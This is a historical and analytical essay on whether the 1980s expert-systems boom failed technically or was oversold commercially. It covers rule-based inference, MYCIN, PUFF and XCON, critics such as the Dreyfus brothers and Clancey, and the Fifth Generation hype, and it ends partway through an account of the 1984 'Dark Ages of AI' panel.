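# Whether the 1980s expert-systems boom was a technical failure or an oversold commercial product

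## What an expert system was and what happened to the business

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying the knowledge of specialists, usually written as if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University began building the first ones in 1965, for chemists and later for doctors. Companies began to use them around 1980, and for most of the following decade businesses and governments in the United States, Europe and Japan spent heavily on them, hoping they could do part of an expert's job. By the early 1990s most of the firms that sold the software and the special machines to run it had closed or changed business. Participants and historians still disagree about why. Some say the technology failed, some say it worked but its promoters oversold it, and others say it did so well that it became part of ordinary software and lost its name.

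*Expert Systems in Business* (Butler Cox, 1987), a report for the London consultancy's corporate subscribers, defined an expert system as a computer system that holds organised knowledge about some area of human expertise and can draw inferences from it for the user. The knowledge may be facts or heuristics (rules of thumb). Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) gave a similar definition in *Expert Systems*, but opened by complaining that the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had helped to raise unrealistic expectations.

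### The parts of a system

An expert system separates the rules of a field from the program that applies them, whereas a conventional program mixes business logic and control instructions in the same code. The knowledge base stores rules and facts about the field. The inference engine selects rules and applies them to the case at hand, and it contains no information about the field itself. Users work with both through an interface, which can usually display the rules behind a conclusion.

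Because of this separation, a firm could sell the engine with an empty knowledge base, as a shell or tool, and leave customers to add their own rules. A finished system with the knowledge for a particular job is called an application.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose a garage has four rules about cars that will not start:

- Rule 1: IF the engine does not turn over AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is flat.
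- Rule 2: IF the battery is flat AND it is more than five years old, THEN it is at the end of its life.
- Rule 3: IF the battery is at the end of its life, THEN the garage should fit a new one.
- Rule 4: IF the battery is flat AND it is five years old or less, THEN the garage should test the alternator.

A mechanic types in that the engine does not turn over, the headlights are dim, and the battery is seven years old. The inference engine can reason forward from these facts, which specialists call forward chaining. Both conditions of Rule 1 hold, so it adds the fact that the battery is flat. That fact and the battery's age satisfy Rule 2, whose conclusion satisfies Rule 3, and the program recommends a new battery. Rule 4 never applies.

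Backward chaining starts from a question, in this case whether the garage should fit a new battery. Only Rule 3 has that conclusion, so the program looks for a rule that could establish Rule 3's condition. It finds Rule 2, which requires the battery to be flat, and Rule 1 could establish that. No rule can establish whether the car's engine turns over, so the program prompts the mechanic for the answer, and then for the state of the headlights. If the headlights are bright, Rule 1 fails. No other rule can show that the battery is flat, so the program abandons this line of reasoning without requesting the battery's age. When it does request the age and the mechanic wants to know why, it can display Rule 2.

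Real rules were seldom so certain. MYCIN, the Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, gave each rule a number for how confident the expert was in it. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) includes a MYCIN rule that runs roughly as follows: if a blood culture contains a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism and the patient's defences are weak, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, called the method for combining these numbers along a chain of rules ad hoc.

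In the garage example, a corroded cable produces a silent engine and dim lights just as a flat battery does, so the program will recommend a new battery in both cases, with no sign of doubt. This is brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail abruptly on cases its rule writers did not foresee. The fault can be repaired by adding to Rule 1 the condition that the cable connections are clean, without changing the inference engine, and this ease of repair was a large part of the appeal. But the change to Rule 1 also alters when Rules 2, 3 and 4 can apply. Anyone can see that effect by reading four rules, but with several thousand, someone has to test for it.

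### How people built one

A knowledge engineer got the rules from the specialist. The historian Thomas Haigh describes the process in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM. The engineer interviewed experts, wrote candidate rules, loaded them into an inference engine and ran test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the source of the error and asked the expert what to change.

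Feigenbaum's 1977 paper gives figures for one such project, PUFF, which read the results of breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco and printed a diagnosis. The engineers worked through 100 cases with a lung specialist and extracted 55 rules, none of which appeared in any textbook of the time. The specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps and contradictions that emerged, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules. The team then ran 150 new cases. PUFF's conclusions agreed with expert readings in roughly 90 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the disease and on how strict a match the team required. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. It was a favourable project, with clean instrument data and a short list of possible diagnoses, and the team tested PUFF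 against expert readings rather than against what the patients turned out to have.

Correcting an expert system could be harder than the PUFF story suggests. The University of Calgary's *Knowledge Based Systems* reproduces a session in which a doctor rejects MYCIN's conclusion that *Pseudomonas* was a possible cause of an infection. The doctor was using TEIRESIAS, a companion program for finding and repairing faulty rules. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which applied only when the organism's broader category was unknown. The doctor replied that the category should have been known. TEIRESIAS then listed two rules that might have supplied it and marked the condition on which each had failed. The doctor judged both rules correct but irrelevant to this patient. Every rule they examined was correct, and MYCIN's conclusion was wrong because a rule was missing.

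Finding such gaps one case at a time is slow, and the only people who can fill them are specialists with other work to do. In 1977 Feigenbaum was already calling the acquisition of knowledge the bottleneck, and the slowness and cost of getting knowledge out of specialists and into rules became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Feigenbaum wrote that experts know more than they realize, but that a patient interviewer working from specific cases could uncover this knowledge. He took a stronger position in an oral history recorded in 2007 and published by the Computer History Museum (2013), rejecting the idea that some tacit knowledge is beyond the reach of any interview. This disagreement matters because, if some expertise cannot be turned into rules, the method has a limit that more interviewing cannot overcome.

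### From general reasoning to specialist knowledge

Expert systems came out of a disagreement about where intelligence comes from. The leading AI project of the early 1960s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, aimed for a method of reasoning that would work on any problem. Its knowledge of a particular subject filled a small table, which Feigenbaum recalled as holding perhaps two dozen facts.

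Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, went to Stanford in 1965 and began work with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg on DENDRAL, a program to infer a molecule's structure from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and records the fragments. Lederberg had an algorithm that could list every structure the laws of valence allow. For all but small molecules the list was enormous, so chemists supplied reasons to rule candidates out. For example, two oxygen atoms in a row make a peroxide, and peroxides are unstable, so the program could discard every candidate that contained the pair. Between 1966 and 1968 the group added more and more chemistry while leaving the search method much as it was, and the answers kept improving. In one analysis, knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left over 1.25 million candidates, but adding a simple theory about a second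 instrument's data left only the correct one.

Feigenbaum concluded that "in the knowledge lies the power," and by 1977 this had become the Stanford group's working principle. The group argued that general problem-solvers were too weak for demanding work, and that human expertise is also specialized, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. Even if the DENDRAL result is sound, it may not extend far. Chemistry gave the program a complete list of possible answers to prune. On the group's next large problem, identifying submarines from underwater sound, Feigenbaum found that no such list existed and that the program needed a different design.

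MYCIN followed in the 1970s as the doctoral project of Ted Shortliffe, who was training as both a physician and a computer scientist. The original version had 200 rules, according to *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter in the Stanford group's book about it. Specialists who rated its early advice mostly approved. MYCIN's larger commercial importance came from EMYCIN ("essential" or "empty" MYCIN), which William van Melle made by removing the rules on infection and keeping the rest. PUFF ran on a version of EMYCIN, and *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) reported applications in several branches of medicine and one in engineering. EMYCIN was the model for the commercial shell. Stanford was soon mailing out hundreds of copies on tape, and Feigenbaum and others saw a business in it.

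### A short chronology

- Around 1980: Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, put XCON to work. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had designed this program to turn customers' orders into specifications for the factory. Most accounts treat it as the first commercial expert system, and the savings the company reported became the industry's standard advertisement.
- From 1980: vendors appeared, a vendor being a firm that sells expert-system tools, machines or services, as distinct from a firm that uses them. IntelliGenetics started in 1980 with a service for analysing genetic sequences and later moved into expert-system tools under the name IntelliCorp. Teknowledge set out to commercialise EMYCIN. Two companies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold Lisp machines, costly workstations built to run Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used.
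- 1981: Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build computers for knowledge-based software, with a budget of around $1 billion as Feigenbaum remembered it. Feigenbaum, who cofounded three companies in the field, led a campaign to present the project as an economic threat to the United States.
- 1983: the American defence research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme, with a self-driving vehicle among its goals. Britain started the Alvey programme in the same year.
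- 1984: at the annual meeting of the American AI association the Yale professor Drew McDermott (no connection with XCON) warned that inflated expectations might end in disaster, with start-ups failing and research money drying up. Some people, McDermott noted, were already calling this prospect the "AI winter". The term now covers any period of falling money and interest in AI, and in particular the one that began in the late 1980s.
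- December 1986 to 1988: *New Scientist* ran the headline "Expert systems: the bubble bursts". In May 1987 the head of Alvey lowered his forecast for the market. Sales of Lisp machines collapsed that year as ordinary workstations learned to run Lisp well enough. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle, and in 1988 it stopped new spending on AI under Strategic Computing.
- Early 1990s: most of the Lisp companies failed, and Japan closed the Fifth Generation project in 1992 with its main goals unmet. Rule-based software carried on under other names, chiefly business rules, which are company policies and procedures written as rules that a program enforces.

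Butler Cox's consultants, who finished their research in the summer of 1987, found that tools for specialised hardware were selling below expectations while tools for microcomputers were selling extremely well. The collapse of the Lisp machine is therefore weak evidence about overall demand for expert systems, since customers who stopped buying the machines may have been buying shells for a few hundred dollars instead.

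### Four meanings of failure

"The expert-systems boom failed" can mean four separate things, and each needs its own evidence.

"Technical failure" can mean that the deployed systems did not work. Deployed systems are those in routine use on real work, and the boom produced far fewer of them than prototypes. Of 104 organisations that answered Butler Cox's questionnaire in 1987, 13 per cent had an expert system in operation and 62 per cent had one in development, on trial or at the experimental stage. Whether the deployed systems worked has to be judged by how accurate they were and what they saved. The survey came too early to show how many of the experiments would go into service.

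A second claim is that the method could not scale, or that owners could not maintain the systems. On this view, a system may give good answers in its first year and be impossible to correct by its sixth. In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh emphasizes that companies bought software to automate expertise and then discovered that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. The relevant evidence includes how many people a system needed, how fast its rules changed, and how long it stayed in use.

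Most expert-system vendors did not prosper. Haigh compares them with relational-database vendors. That industry also began with disputed ideas, university prototypes and young companies, but it produced Oracle. A vendor can do badly, however, even when its product is useful. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that IntelliCorp's customers learned the method with its tools and then rewrote their systems in conventional languages, partly because their own computing departments insisted. By his account, IntelliCorp lost sales even though its customers kept their systems. Feigenbaum helped to found the company and had reason to prefer this explanation, so it needs supporting evidence from customers.

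Finally, the forecasts may have been wrong. In 1987 market researchers expected European spending on expert-system products to grow five- to tenfold by 1992. A market that doubled in that period would have grown well but still fallen far short of that forecast. DARPA's programme also made promises about capability, assuming that expert systems, language understanding and computer vision would all be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. The failure of the self-driving vehicle counts against that assumption, though a program advising on bank loans did not depend on it.

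Whether the systems worked, whether the vendors survived and whether the market met its forecasts are separate questions. A company could own a working system from a vendor that went bankrupt, in a market that missed every forecast. A vendor could also do well for some years by selling tools to buyers who never got past a prototype. A good part of the sales were probably of that kind, since trials far outnumbered working systems in 1987. The most common shortcut is to infer from the bankruptcies that the technology was at fault. That inference needs evidence that customers stopped buying because their systems failed or cost too much to maintain, and not because a cheaper computer or a rewritten program now did the same job.

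## The view that the technology failed

The vendors' bankruptcies are weak evidence against the technology. Critics had better arguments, and they published the main ones while the industry was still growing. They argued that specialists cannot state much of what they know, and that the rules they do supply leave out the reasons behind them. They also argued that rules interfere with one another as they accumulate, and that a finished system neither learns from use nor has common sense. If the critics were right that the method itself was defective, better management and more modest advertising would only have delayed the trouble.

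Many writers still hold that the technology failed. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compared the expert-systems boom with the present one in large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Senator lists brittleness, lack of common sense, inability to learn and the expense of upkeep among the limitations that led people to regard expert systems as a failed technology. *AI's Euclid's Elements Moment* (2025) goes further, calling the decline "a fundamental representational crisis" that a shortage of money or computing power cannot explain. However, the four limitations Senator lists are separable, and they do not all explain the same kind of failure.

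### Knowledge that specialists cannot state

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. An expert system that depends on interviews will lack the part they cannot tell, which philosophers call tacit knowledge.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart applied this idea to expert systems in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. They described five stages in learning a skill. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, a later essay, illustrate them with driving and chess:

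- A novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour, or exchanging chess pieces whenever the captured pieces are worth more than the lost ones.
- An advanced beginner has seen enough examples to use cues that have no exact definition, for instance the sound of a straining engine or a weakness on the king's side.
- A competent performer notices too many cues to weigh them all, and so chooses a plan that makes only some of them matter. A player who decides to attack the king can ignore weaknesses in their own position.
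- A proficient performer sees at once what the goal should be, but still works out by rule how to reach it.
- An expert sees what to do as well. The right move simply occurs to a chess master.

On this account, knowledge engineers ask experts for rules that the experts no longer use. Experts can recall the rules they learned in early training, and a program that follows those rules will do better than a beginner and may be useful, but it will not match the experts themselves. The Dreyfuses found support in Feigenbaum's own interviews with experts. When Feigenbaum suggested a rule that an expert seemed to be following, the expert would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it was not really true. At that point, Feigenbaum wrote, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

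Feigenbaum explained the experts' silence differently. People learn to tie their shoes by thinking about each step and later do it without attention, but Feigenbaum believed the steps remain in "compiled" form. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) conceded that this picture is "not provably mistaken". They thought it implausible because experts act so quickly and easily, because expert systems had not reached true expert level in fields where anyone could check, and because neural networks could behave with some intelligence without containing a theory of their subject. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also noted that Herbert Simon, a founder of rule-based AI, had come to think that experts draw on tens of thousands of remembered situations.

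The speed of experts is weak evidence that they don't follow rules, since compiled rules would also run quickly. The claim that rule-based programs perform worse than experts matters more, and whether it holds seems to vary by field. The Dreyfuses' main example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, built partly on advice from master players. It once beat a state champion, who then won six games against it by mail. After 35 years of work it could beat any amateur but was no champion, though few companies needed performance at that level. PUFF came close to the specialists' readings of breathing tests, and it worked from measurements, so it did not need a doctor's eye or ear. The Dreyfus argument is strongest for skills that depend on recognising patterns that have no names, and it is much weaker for tasks like PUFF's, where an instrument has already turned the case into numbers.

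Whether rules could capture tacit knowledge even in principle is disputed. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reports that the sociologist Harry Collins treated bodily skills such as cycling as fully explicable by physics, which riders just cannot calculate fast enough to use while riding. If so, a computer might use rules that a rider cannot. Cheng disagrees, citing Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force already applied, which depends on the wrist's previous angle. Cheng argues that separate if-then rules can never capture variables that depend on each other in this way, and that expert systems encoded only the "shallowest, most regularized layer" of expertise.

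Cheng also offers a proof that no complete set of readable rules can describe a large language model. Cheng reasons that such a set would amount to an expert system, and that expert systems are weaker than language models. The expert systems people built, usually with hundreds or thousands of handwritten rules, were weaker. But this does not establish that every possible set of rules would be, including sets too large for anyone to write. The argument therefore supports only a practical limit, close to the one Collins described.

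Engineers could also use other software to handle some of the continuous relationships that trouble Cheng. Bobrow and colleagues describe the Dipmeter Advisor, which the oil-services company Schlumberger built to interpret the tilt of rock layers around a borehole. Conventional programs analysed the instrument's signal, and rules then interpreted the result.

Recent work suggests that some knowledge experts cannot state can still be put into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models infer the reasoning behind experts' decisions from examples and describe it in a way that helps novices. A description that helps a novice is not yet a rule that a program can run. *BC Protocol* (2026) argues that 1980s knowledge engineering failed to scale because engineers had to force an expert's judgement into discrete rules for a brittle program.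 Experts can now give their reasoning in ordinary language, which is the form needed to train language models. If this is correct, the 1980s method was at fault, but interviewing experts was not hopeless.

The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck best explains why so few prototypes became working systems and why the market fell short of its forecasts. Bobrow and colleagues, who built such systems themselves, wrote in 1986 that a large system took years and tens of worker-years to develop, and that the best experts were the people their employers could least spare. Relying on one expert was also risky. The Dipmeter team learned late in the project that the specialist whose knowledge it had encoded worked very differently from others in the field. The bottleneck may also help explain what happened to the vendors. Senator argues that shells were a poor business because the main cost of a system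 was acquiring the knowledge, which an empty shell left to the customer.

The difficulty of capturing experts' knowledge explains less about systems already in service, because a program that lacked too much of that knowledge should have failed its trials. Builders also had ways to limit the problem. Bobrow and colleagues advised watching experts solve real cases instead of asking how they did it, and choosing problems that take an expert an hour or two. Xerox assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing, so it intended Pride, its system for designing the paper paths inside copiers, as an assistant. When Pride ran out of acceptable changes to a design, it prompted the engineer for guidance.

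### Rules without their reasons

MYCIN's rules were good enough to diagnose infections, so William Clancey, a member of the Stanford group, tried to use them to teach medical students through a tutoring program, GUIDON. If the rules contained what the specialists knew, GUIDON could pass that knowledge on. Clancey (1983) explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that GUIDON could do little for students because MYCIN could display the rule it was applying but had no record of why the rule was correct.

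Clancey's main example is a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline binds to growing bone and discolours the permanent teeth, which is undesirable, so doctors avoid giving it to young children. MYCIN contained only the child's age and the prohibition, without the reasoning that connects them.

The rule leaves out the intermediate steps because they are the same for nearly every patient and a doctor has no need to go through them each time. Many physicians whom Clancey's group asked could not readily explain rules they believed and followed. The omission matters when a child has an infection that might be fatal. A doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth can decide to break it, but the rule base does not record whether a prohibition protects a child's teeth or a child's life.

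A knowledge engineer could repair this rule by adding an exception for life-threatening infections, but someone would have to foresee the exceptions to hundreds of other rules too. Some are very hard to foresee. Clancey describes an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a form of meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not been there. Unusual winds had carried the organism to them. A doctor who understands how infection spreads can make sense of these cases, but a program that only associates the disease with travel cannot. Such programs are brittle because their rules record conclusions without the model of the world that produced them.

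Builders knew about the gap early. Randall Davis, who developed MYCIN's explanation facility, wrote in 1976 that the program lacked justifications for its rules. The listed subjects of his 1982 review of the field, *Expert Systems: Where Are We? And Where Do We Go from Here?*, include causality and structural models, the kind of knowledge that MYCIN's rules omitted. Bobrow and colleagues acknowledged that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment cures them. By the end of the decade, this complaint had become a standard reason for dismissing the early systems. Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, examined the claim that such "shallow" methods have "inherent and fatal shortcomings", including abrupt failure, trouble with novel problems and an inability to detect when a case is out of range.

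Deeper systems did exist in laboratories. Sophie, for example, computed from first principles how a device should behave and used any mismatch with its actual behavior to find the faulty part. According to Bobrow and colleagues, such programs were usually too slow for large practical problems, and in 1986 only researchers used them.

Spelling out the reasons also has drawbacks. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the example of a doctor's habit of asking a general question before a specific one. A designer could replace the habit with the conditions that justify it, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare. The program would then have to find out whether the doctor was in a hurry, and it might not ask the general question in other situations where asking it would help.

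The defenders' best reply comes from Clancey himself, who grants in his paper that MYCIN solved problems well without any of this knowledge. MYCIN was also meant for physicians, who could overrule it. This reply works well for a doctor with some experience of infections. It is less reassuring for a junior employee who consults the program because no specialist is available, since that person is the least likely to know when a rule shouldn't be applied.

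The damage from the missing reasons therefore depends on how often unusual cases arose and on who was using the system. Their absence could make a deployed system give wrong answers, but only on some cases. It probably did more harm to maintenance, because a new engineer cannot safely change a rule whose purpose nobody wrote down.

### Rules that interfere with one another

Programmers at first treated rules as modular, assuming they could change one without changing the others. Clancey recalled in 1993 that by 1978 members of the Stanford group were already giving up this view and treating a knowledge base as a single design.

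A MYCIN rule about whether an organism needs oxygen to grow shows why. The rule applies only if the program has reached no conclusion on that question and the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago. MYCIN then infers that the organism may be one of the slower-growing kinds. It tries this rule only after all the ordinary rules on the subject. If an engineer adds an ordinary rule that draws a tentative conclusion about oxygen for some of the same patients, the old rule stops applying to them, though nobody has edited it and the new rule does not mention it.

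The order of conditions within a rule can matter too. One MYCIN rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The two conditions could logically come in either order, but checking age first keeps the program from asking whether a young child is an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule shows later authors that the order has a purpose. The meanings of terms also drifted. Clancey found that MYCIN's authors had come to use "significant", when describing a laboratory culture, to cover both evidence of infection and freedom from contamination. Each new rule that used the word made its meaning vaguer. When Clancey's group reorganised the knowledge base into a successor called NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for.

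Arithmetic suggests why this gets worse as a system grows. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other. That is 6 pairs for the four rules of the garage example, 19,900 for MYCIN's original 200, and more than 6 million for 3,500, about the size of XCON in 1986. Most pairs have no terms in common and so cannot interact directly, but if the share that interact stays constant, ten times as many rules will produce about a hundred times as many interactions. Designers can lower that share by dividing the knowledge base into largely unrelated parts, but this takes the kind of planning that adding one rule at a time was supposed to make unnecessary.

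Builders of expert systems conceded much of this. XCON's maintainers sometimes had to redesign a group of rules because of interactions with earlier ones, and the system was expensive to maintain, though Bobrow and colleagues judged it well worth the cost. They called the cost of maintaining expert systems in general "substantial" and reported that some projects ended suddenly when their owners recognized that cost too late. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same problem as one reason the field moved to machine learning, writing that expert systems became brittle at scale.

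Defenders of expert systems reply that every large program has this problem. Teknowledge used to end its presentations with a slide that read "Knowledge engineering is more than software engineering", and later added "(But not much more.)" Clancey thought that a rule base needed documentation and a clear structure like any other program. The fair comparison is therefore with conventional code, and rules had some advantage over it. Digital Equipment had tried and failed three times to automate its configuration work before XCON. Bobrow and colleagues attribute those failures partly to conventional programming, which made it hard to see how the pieces of the system interacted. Their article is a sympathetic source, since it describes three projects they considered successful, including one of their own.

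If rule interaction did cause expert systems to fail, it did so after deployment, by making them expensive to maintain. This could explain why large systems were abandoned in fields where the facts changed often, but it has little bearing on small ones. An engineer can read PUFF's 55 rules in an afternoon, and many of the systems that companies built with cheap microcomputer shells were probably closer in size to PUFF than to XCON.

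### No learning and no common sense

An expert system applied its rules the same way every time, which was an advantage over a tired or inattentive human but also meant that it repeated its mistakes. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the failure of expert systems as a model of general intelligence to their dependence on designers for facts and rules, which left them unable to learn patterns from data. When products, prices or regulations changed, a person had to find the affected rules and edit them.

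Researchers already knew that a program could learn rules. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Meta-DENDRAL, an extension of the Stanford chemistry program that used examples to learn rules for interpreting mass spectra. But most companies lacked a large store of past cases in a form a computer could use. Dhar places the shift to machine learning in the late 1980s and 1990s, as databases matured and data became plentiful. Dhar adds that the shift created a new bottleneck, because people had to translate scans and doctors' notes into features the program could process.

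Learning from examples could also go wrong in ways that were hard to detect. The Dreyfuses retell what they call a legend about an army project to train a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on the original photographs but failed on new ones. All the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. A knowledge engineer who wrote the equivalent rule would have seen the error, but nobody could have found it by reading the network's connections.

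In some cases the ability to learn would have made no difference. Bobrow and colleagues describe DARN, a prototype at Xerox for diagnosing faults in a disk drive whose repairs took up 30 to 50 per cent of a service group's resources. After three months' work the project paused for another three, during which Xerox replaced the drive with one that had a single, easily exchanged circuit board. There was no longer enough of a problem to justify the system.

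Programs' lack of common sense was a more basic limit. The Dreyfuses date the trouble to around 1970, when programs meant to understand children's stories proved to lack the ordinary knowledge of a four-year-old. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation, but by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. John McCarthy had proposed a research programme on common sense in 1958. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepted the brothers' history as roughly correct, though incomplete, and added that the programme had looked difficult from the beginning. Douglas Lenat's CYC project later tried to write common sense down as a vast store of formal statements, but Dhar reports that it did not work as its designers had hoped.

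Knowledge engineers got round this obstacle by building expert systems for fields that specialists could handle without everyday knowledge of people and things. The Dreyfuses granted that the programs "give impressive performances" within such fields. Bobrow and colleagues called common-sense knowledge a "tar pit". They advised companies to avoid tasks that depend on understanding English, on complicated spatial relations or on people's intentions, and to look for work that is "fairly routine and mundane, not exotic and rare". They followed this advice themselves when they declined to build a system for designing device controllers, because each controller had its own requirements and past cases would have been little guide to the next.

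This is the defenders' most general reply, and it answers the critics' other arguments too. A narrow, routine field has fewer unspoken skills to capture, fewer surprising cases and fewer rules to interact. The reply succeeds as a defence of particular systems, but Senator points out that the problem an expert system solved was often a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up only a little of a doctor's time, so even a perfect diagnostic program would hardly have changed how many patients a doctor could see. Users might accept partial help and still not find it worth much. Such help was valuable where the narrow task was holding up a business. For example, Xerox built Pride partly because engineers lacked access to the methods for checking their own designs.

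Because expert systems were restricted to narrow fields, their market was also smaller than the forecasts implied. A suitable task had to be valuable, bounded and routine, and it required an articulate specialist with time to spare. Many jobs that people call expert fail at least one of these tests. Of the critics' four arguments, the lack of common sense is therefore the best technical explanation for the missed forecasts. It also best explains the failure of DARPA's self-driving vehicle, which had to cope with whatever appeared on the road.

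Senator compares language models with expert systems on the same points. Language models acquire their knowledge from text on the internet, so nobody has to interview a specialist for each rule, and they cover far more subjects than any expert system did. But nobody has checked that knowledge, and people can hardly inspect it, whereas anyone could read MYCIN's rules. Senator distinguishes three ways for a boom to end: in disillusionment, in a realistic understanding of what the technology can do, or in an "explosion" that meets or exceeds expectations. The expert-systems boom seems to Senator to have ended in disillusionment, and the first lesson drawn from its history is that researchers should be more careful about what they claim.

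## The view that a working technology was oversold

Most of the critics' arguments are weaker when a system's field is narrow, so one can argue that the programs did roughly what their builders designed them to do and that the problem was what promoters said about them. On this view, buyers expected machines that could do an expert's job and were disappointed to get tools for writing rules.

Many businesses exaggerate and survive, so a few books that overstated what expert systems could do would not be enough to support this view. Its defenders need to show that the promises attracted customers the technology could not satisfy, and that it satisfied the customers it suited.

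### The Fifth Generation campaign

The largest promises came from Feigenbaum. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about the Japanese project. *The fifth generation* (1984), a magazine extract, describes Japan's plan to build a computer that could hold a conversation, understand speech and pictures, learn and make decisions. Japan planned to spend about $450 million of public money over ten years and expected industry to match or even double that sum. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that such machines would raise the productivity of professionals "by orders of magnitude" and might give Japan an "unequivocal advantage" over the rest of the world by the mid-1990s. The United States had no comparable plan, and they urged it to start at once. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes Feigenbaum's call for "a kind of space shuttle program"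 for knowledge systems.

The book's claims for existing programs were bold but had some basis. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the machines often reasoned as well as the people who had instructed them, or better, which was arguably true in a field as narrow as DENDRAL's chemistry. They compared the state of the art to the motor car in 1890, hand-built and awkward, and explained that the Japanese meant to mass-produce the technology. They listed "the problems of putting human knowledge into machine form" among the nuisances that would disappear along the way. Feigenbaum had called this problem the field's bottleneck six years earlier, and nobody had found a way round it since, so the programme they wanted America to imitate depended on a research result that did not exist.

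Their description of the Tokyo institute is more modest than their forecast. In August 1982 they found forty researchers sharing long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. Some of the researchers came from companies that expected the project to embarrass Japan.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a contemptuous review of the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He quoted its passages about a robot that never tires of old people's stories, a mechanical doctor, and a newspaper that learns what makes its reader laugh, and pointed out that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies selling AI software. Simon and Newell had written in 1958 that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that in the "visible future" they would handle every kind of problem the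 human mind can. Weizenbaum thought the Japanese were repeating that unkept promise twenty-five years later.

John McCarthy was a friendlier reader, and therefore a more useful one. In a 1983 review of *The Fifth Generation* in Reason magazine, he had little doubt that the Japanese would build their parallel computers, which was straightforward engineering, but he thought goals that needed scientific discoveries could not be scheduled. When he visited the institute and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. Still, he thought this round of publicity had more facts behind it than earlier ones, because expert systems were starting to produce results that companies would pay for. He accepted the programs and rejected the timetable years before the market turned, so his view is hard to dismiss as hindsight.

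The press was less discriminating. According to Weizenbaum, a *Newsweek* cover story of July 1983 gave much the same reasons as the book for heavy American investment. *Fortune*, in a passage that Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote with approval, ranked the arrival of a machine as intelligent as people among "the most significant events in human history". *Computers that think in Japanese?* (1984), a newspaper review, said that success could easily make Japan the world's dominant industrial power. McCarthy had noticed that such publicity came round about every seven years, when every editor wanted an AI story for a while and then tired of it.

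### The "Dark Ages" panel

Researchers discussed the danger at the American AI association's 1984 meeting in Austin, Texas, on a panel chaired by Drew McDermott and published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott asked the audience to imagine that five years later Strategic Computing had collapsed because its vehicles would not roll, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere, and the Japanese government had left computing altogether. In this scenario, every start-up had failed, Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other large companies had lost interest, and researchers who could not get money for anything connected with AI were hurriedly renaming their projects. McDermott called this the worst case and thought even a milder version unlikely.

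Roger Schank, a Yale professor who had started companies, described how a backlash might happen. Large corporations were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. Those groups would disappoint, and company presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials about the wasted millions. Schank also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system firms and believed the programs held everything a person knew. When Schank objected that nobody knew how to build such a program yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

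John McDermott, XCON's designer, doubted that disappointed customers would walk away. People might misjudge what a system could do, how much training its builders needed, how many projects would succeed or how often the program would make mistakes, but he argued that they would simply become better informed. He said potential buyers were usually more cautious than he was. An audience member disagreed, saying that companies training their staff from a book and a tutorial had high hopes for the software they would produce.

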